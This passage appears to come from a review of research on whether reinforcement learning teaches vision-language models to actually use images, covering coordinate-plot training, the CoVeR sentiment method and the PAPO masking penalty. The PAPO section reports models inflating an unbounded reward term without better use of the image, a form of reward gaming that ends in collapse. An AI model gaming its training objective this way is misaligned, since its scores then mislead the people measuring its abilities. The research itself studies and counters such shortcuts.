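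The cause is unclear because the researchers changed four things from the shorter runs. They trained for longer, used unfiltered questions, changed the reward and let training alter the image encoder.

The three models trained on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were common to all three. Their wrong answers were nearly always identical. In 14 cases, they answered 1 when the right answer was −1. Models trained with real diagrams made many of the same mistakes. The grey-canvas models can't have learned these errors from pictures they never saw, so training probably strengthened habits they already had.

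### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues argue that the model should need the image to answer the training questions correctly, and that the questions should be neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

The second condition matters because this kind of training compares responses to the same question. If all of them are right or all are wrong, correctness gives the model nothing to prefer. With five responses and a probability $p$ that each is right, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

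$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 5% when $p$ is 0.01.

To meet both conditions, the researchers generated 2,880 questions about coordinate plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. Half asked for the coordinate of a point identified only by a description, as in the K8 pair, and half asked which point fitted a description. Before training, they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question 16 times with the plot and 16 times without it. Without the plot, only 133 of 46,080 answers were right. On 93% of the questions, the model was right more often with the plot than without it, but still got some of its 16 answers with the plot wrong.

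They trained the model with an ordinary reward for correct answers in the required format. On new plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had, its accuracy at finding an unnamed point and reading that point's coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. A second run with a different random seed reached 89.5%.

The trained model needed the plots. When grey canvases replaced them at test, it gave its default answer and scored zero, as it had before training. On a larger set, all the models scored about 7–8% without the image, roughly what guessing among the 14 possible coordinates would give.

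Training on grey canvases produced none of the gain. After 30 steps, models trained with real plots scored 35.4 points higher than those trained on grey canvases, averaged over four seeds. This is the opposite of the geometry result, and it is expected from the design because models without the plots almost never earned a reward for a correct answer.

In a third comparison, the researchers kept the real plots and added a caption of each one to the training prompt. The captions alone were enough to answer 58% of the questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots. By step 30, these models got 97–99% of their training answers right, about the same as models trained without captions. But when tested on the plots alone, they had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the others. The models learned much less from the same images when captions gave them an easier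 route to the answer.

### How far the skill transferred

The trained model also improved at related questions it hadn't practised. On the 20-point plots, accuracy rose from 61% to 89% when an arrow marked the point and from 62% to 95% when the question named it. On a separate set of named-point pairs, built before the training questions, paired accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%.

Transfer to other formats was weak. Paired accuracy on a different style of marked plot rose by only 3 to 5 points. A test with tables left little room for improvement, because the untrained model already scored 99.3%. Ye and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on photographs, where it is much harder to make sure that only the image contains the answer.

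Training only on plots also harmed other abilities. The researchers compared mixtures of plot questions and ordinary picture questions from ViRL39K, doing one 30-step training run on each mixture.

| Share of plot questions | Finding unnamed points | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% |
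| All | 80.0% | 41.9% |

When plot questions made up one third of the training questions, the model gained most of the new skill and kept its accuracy on ordinary questions, but it missed most of the improvement that training on ordinary questions alone would have brought. That seems a good trade if a task depends on finding things in pictures.

The image encoder didn't change during the plot training, so the language model must have learned to make better use of the same visual information. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to act in four simulated environments. Probes of the image encoder stayed about as accurate, while probes of the language model's layers improved, and those layers attended more to the image. Increasing the model's attention to the image by a fixed amount, without this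 training, reproduced part of the gain in visual question answering.

### CoVeR: training each input as a judge

Unlike a coordinate plot, the tone of a conversation has no exact answer, and researchers can't easily generate thousands of clips in which only the speaker's face shows the sarcasm. Wang and colleagues, who built MR-Bench, instead changed how a model learns from existing sentiment data, using a method they call Counterfactual-View Reliability learning (CoVeR).

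During training, CoVeR runs a small sentiment model on each clip with text, sound and video together, and again with each input alone. Each single-input run is trained on a label for that input. If the words are cheerful and the face is angry, the text-only run is trained to predict "positive" and the video-only run "negative". People supplied these labels for the Chinese datasets, and separate single-input models produced them for the English ones.

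If the sound or video judge confidently disagrees with the text judge, the researchers don't use the clip's overall label to train the combined prediction. They leave it out because all the runs share the same parameters. For a sarcastic remark with cheerful words, the text label would push those parameters towards "positive" while the overall label pushed them towards "negative".

In an ablation on one Chinese dataset, training the judges raised accuracy on conflicting clips from 38.7% to 41.3%, and withholding the combined signal raised it to 47.7%. The gain on MR-Bench was smaller:

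| Model | Misleading words | Misleading face or gesture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without CoVeR | 58.8% | 93.1% | 76.0% |
| CoVeR | 61.7% | 93.6% | 77.7% |
| CoVeR, robust mode | 63.0% | 84.8% | 73.9% |
| Always "negative" | 61.9% | 83.6% | 72.8% |

CoVeR solved about 18 more of the 620 clips with misleading words, but its score on them was still no better than always answering "negative". On the other clips, it did much better than that rule. The words still overrode the other inputs nearly as often as before. Adding the text made the model wrong on 30.1% of the misleading-word clips it could solve from sound and video alone, down from 32.2%.

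In robust mode, judges that disagree with the text judge can also overrule the combined prediction at test time. Compared with ordinary CoVeR, this solved about eight more clips with misleading words but about 25 fewer with misleading faces or gestures, and it took six times as long to run. Robust mode is therefore worse on this test, but it might be worthwhile for a collection where misleading words were much more common than misleading faces or gestures.

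Ordinary CoVeR adds no computation at test time, but each pass through the training data takes 5.7 times as long. It also requires a label for each input and advance knowledge of which input tends to dominate. More seriously, it withholds the combined signal from clips where the inputs clash, which are the best examples for learning to resolve a clash. CoVeR may keep the words from distorting what the model learns about faces and voices, but it does little to teach the model when a cheerful sentence said with an angry face is sarcastic.

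### Penalising answers that ignore a masked image

Another approach builds the ablation into training. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO, which hides about 60% of the image and checks how much less likely the model's response becomes. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\text{reward for correct answers} + \gamma \times \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{question, image})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{question, masked image})}.$$

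If a response has a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, and it would be zero if masking made no difference. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this term counts.

PAPO improved average accuracy by 4.4% to 17.5% in relative terms over two standard forms of reinforcement learning. The 17.5% figure overstates the benefit, because the standard 7-billion-parameter model it was compared with had broken down late in training. In the other comparison at that size, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. On the four tests that depended most on the image, the average rose by about 5 points, but three quarters of that gain came from a single counting test.

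The added term has no upper limit, so a model can increase it without making better use of the image. With a weight of 0.04, twice the best setting, the smaller model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for standard training. A collapsed model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning. The researchers reduced the problem by also penalising randomness in the model's outputs, but the run with the high weight still collapsed. Larger models collapsed at lower weights. Masking the whole image worked less well and led to faster collapse, perhaps because the model could increase the term by responding to whether a picture was present, regardless of what it showed.

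Several later papers try to make the signal more precise. *PRPO* (2026) criticizes PAPO for treating every word of a response alike when only a few depend on the picture. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses masking to find those words and concentrates training on them, which added about 10% to the training time. But *PRPO* argues that a single measure of dependence can also pick out noise. *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) found that, for judging image quality, comparing the original image with a degraded one worked better than masking.

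In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) required the response to change when part of the image is hidden, and added the opposite requirement that it stay the same when the image has only a little noise. This addresses a weakness of PAPO, which rewards sensitivity to the image even when the model uses the image incorrectly. Their method averaged 69.7% across ten tests, compared with 65.4% for standard training and 67.2% for PAPO. The masking term alone reached 68.1% and the noise term alone 67.0%, so both seem to help. They tested only two sizes of one model.

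Gao and colleagues justify their method with blind tests, in which models given standard training were almost as accurate without images. One model even scored 3.5% higher on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, when the images were removed. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ye and colleagues, whose untrained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 68.2% to 36.6% on MathVista without images. Their model trained on data that was one-third plot questions fell from 69.6% to 36.7%. It is too early to conclude that standard training usually makes models ignore images, because the models were trained differently and the studies may have scored different sets of questions.

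Higher benchmark scores don't show whether these penalties teach a model to use the right part of an image, because Ye and colleagues' blind-trained models also scored higher. Matched pairs are a better test. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 687 pairs in which a small change to the picture changes the answer. Five models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools such as zooming had a paired accuracy of 7.1–10.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were built from, scored 9.2%. Learning to zoom in evidently didn't teach them to update their answers when the picture changed. Among newer commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 78.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.2%.
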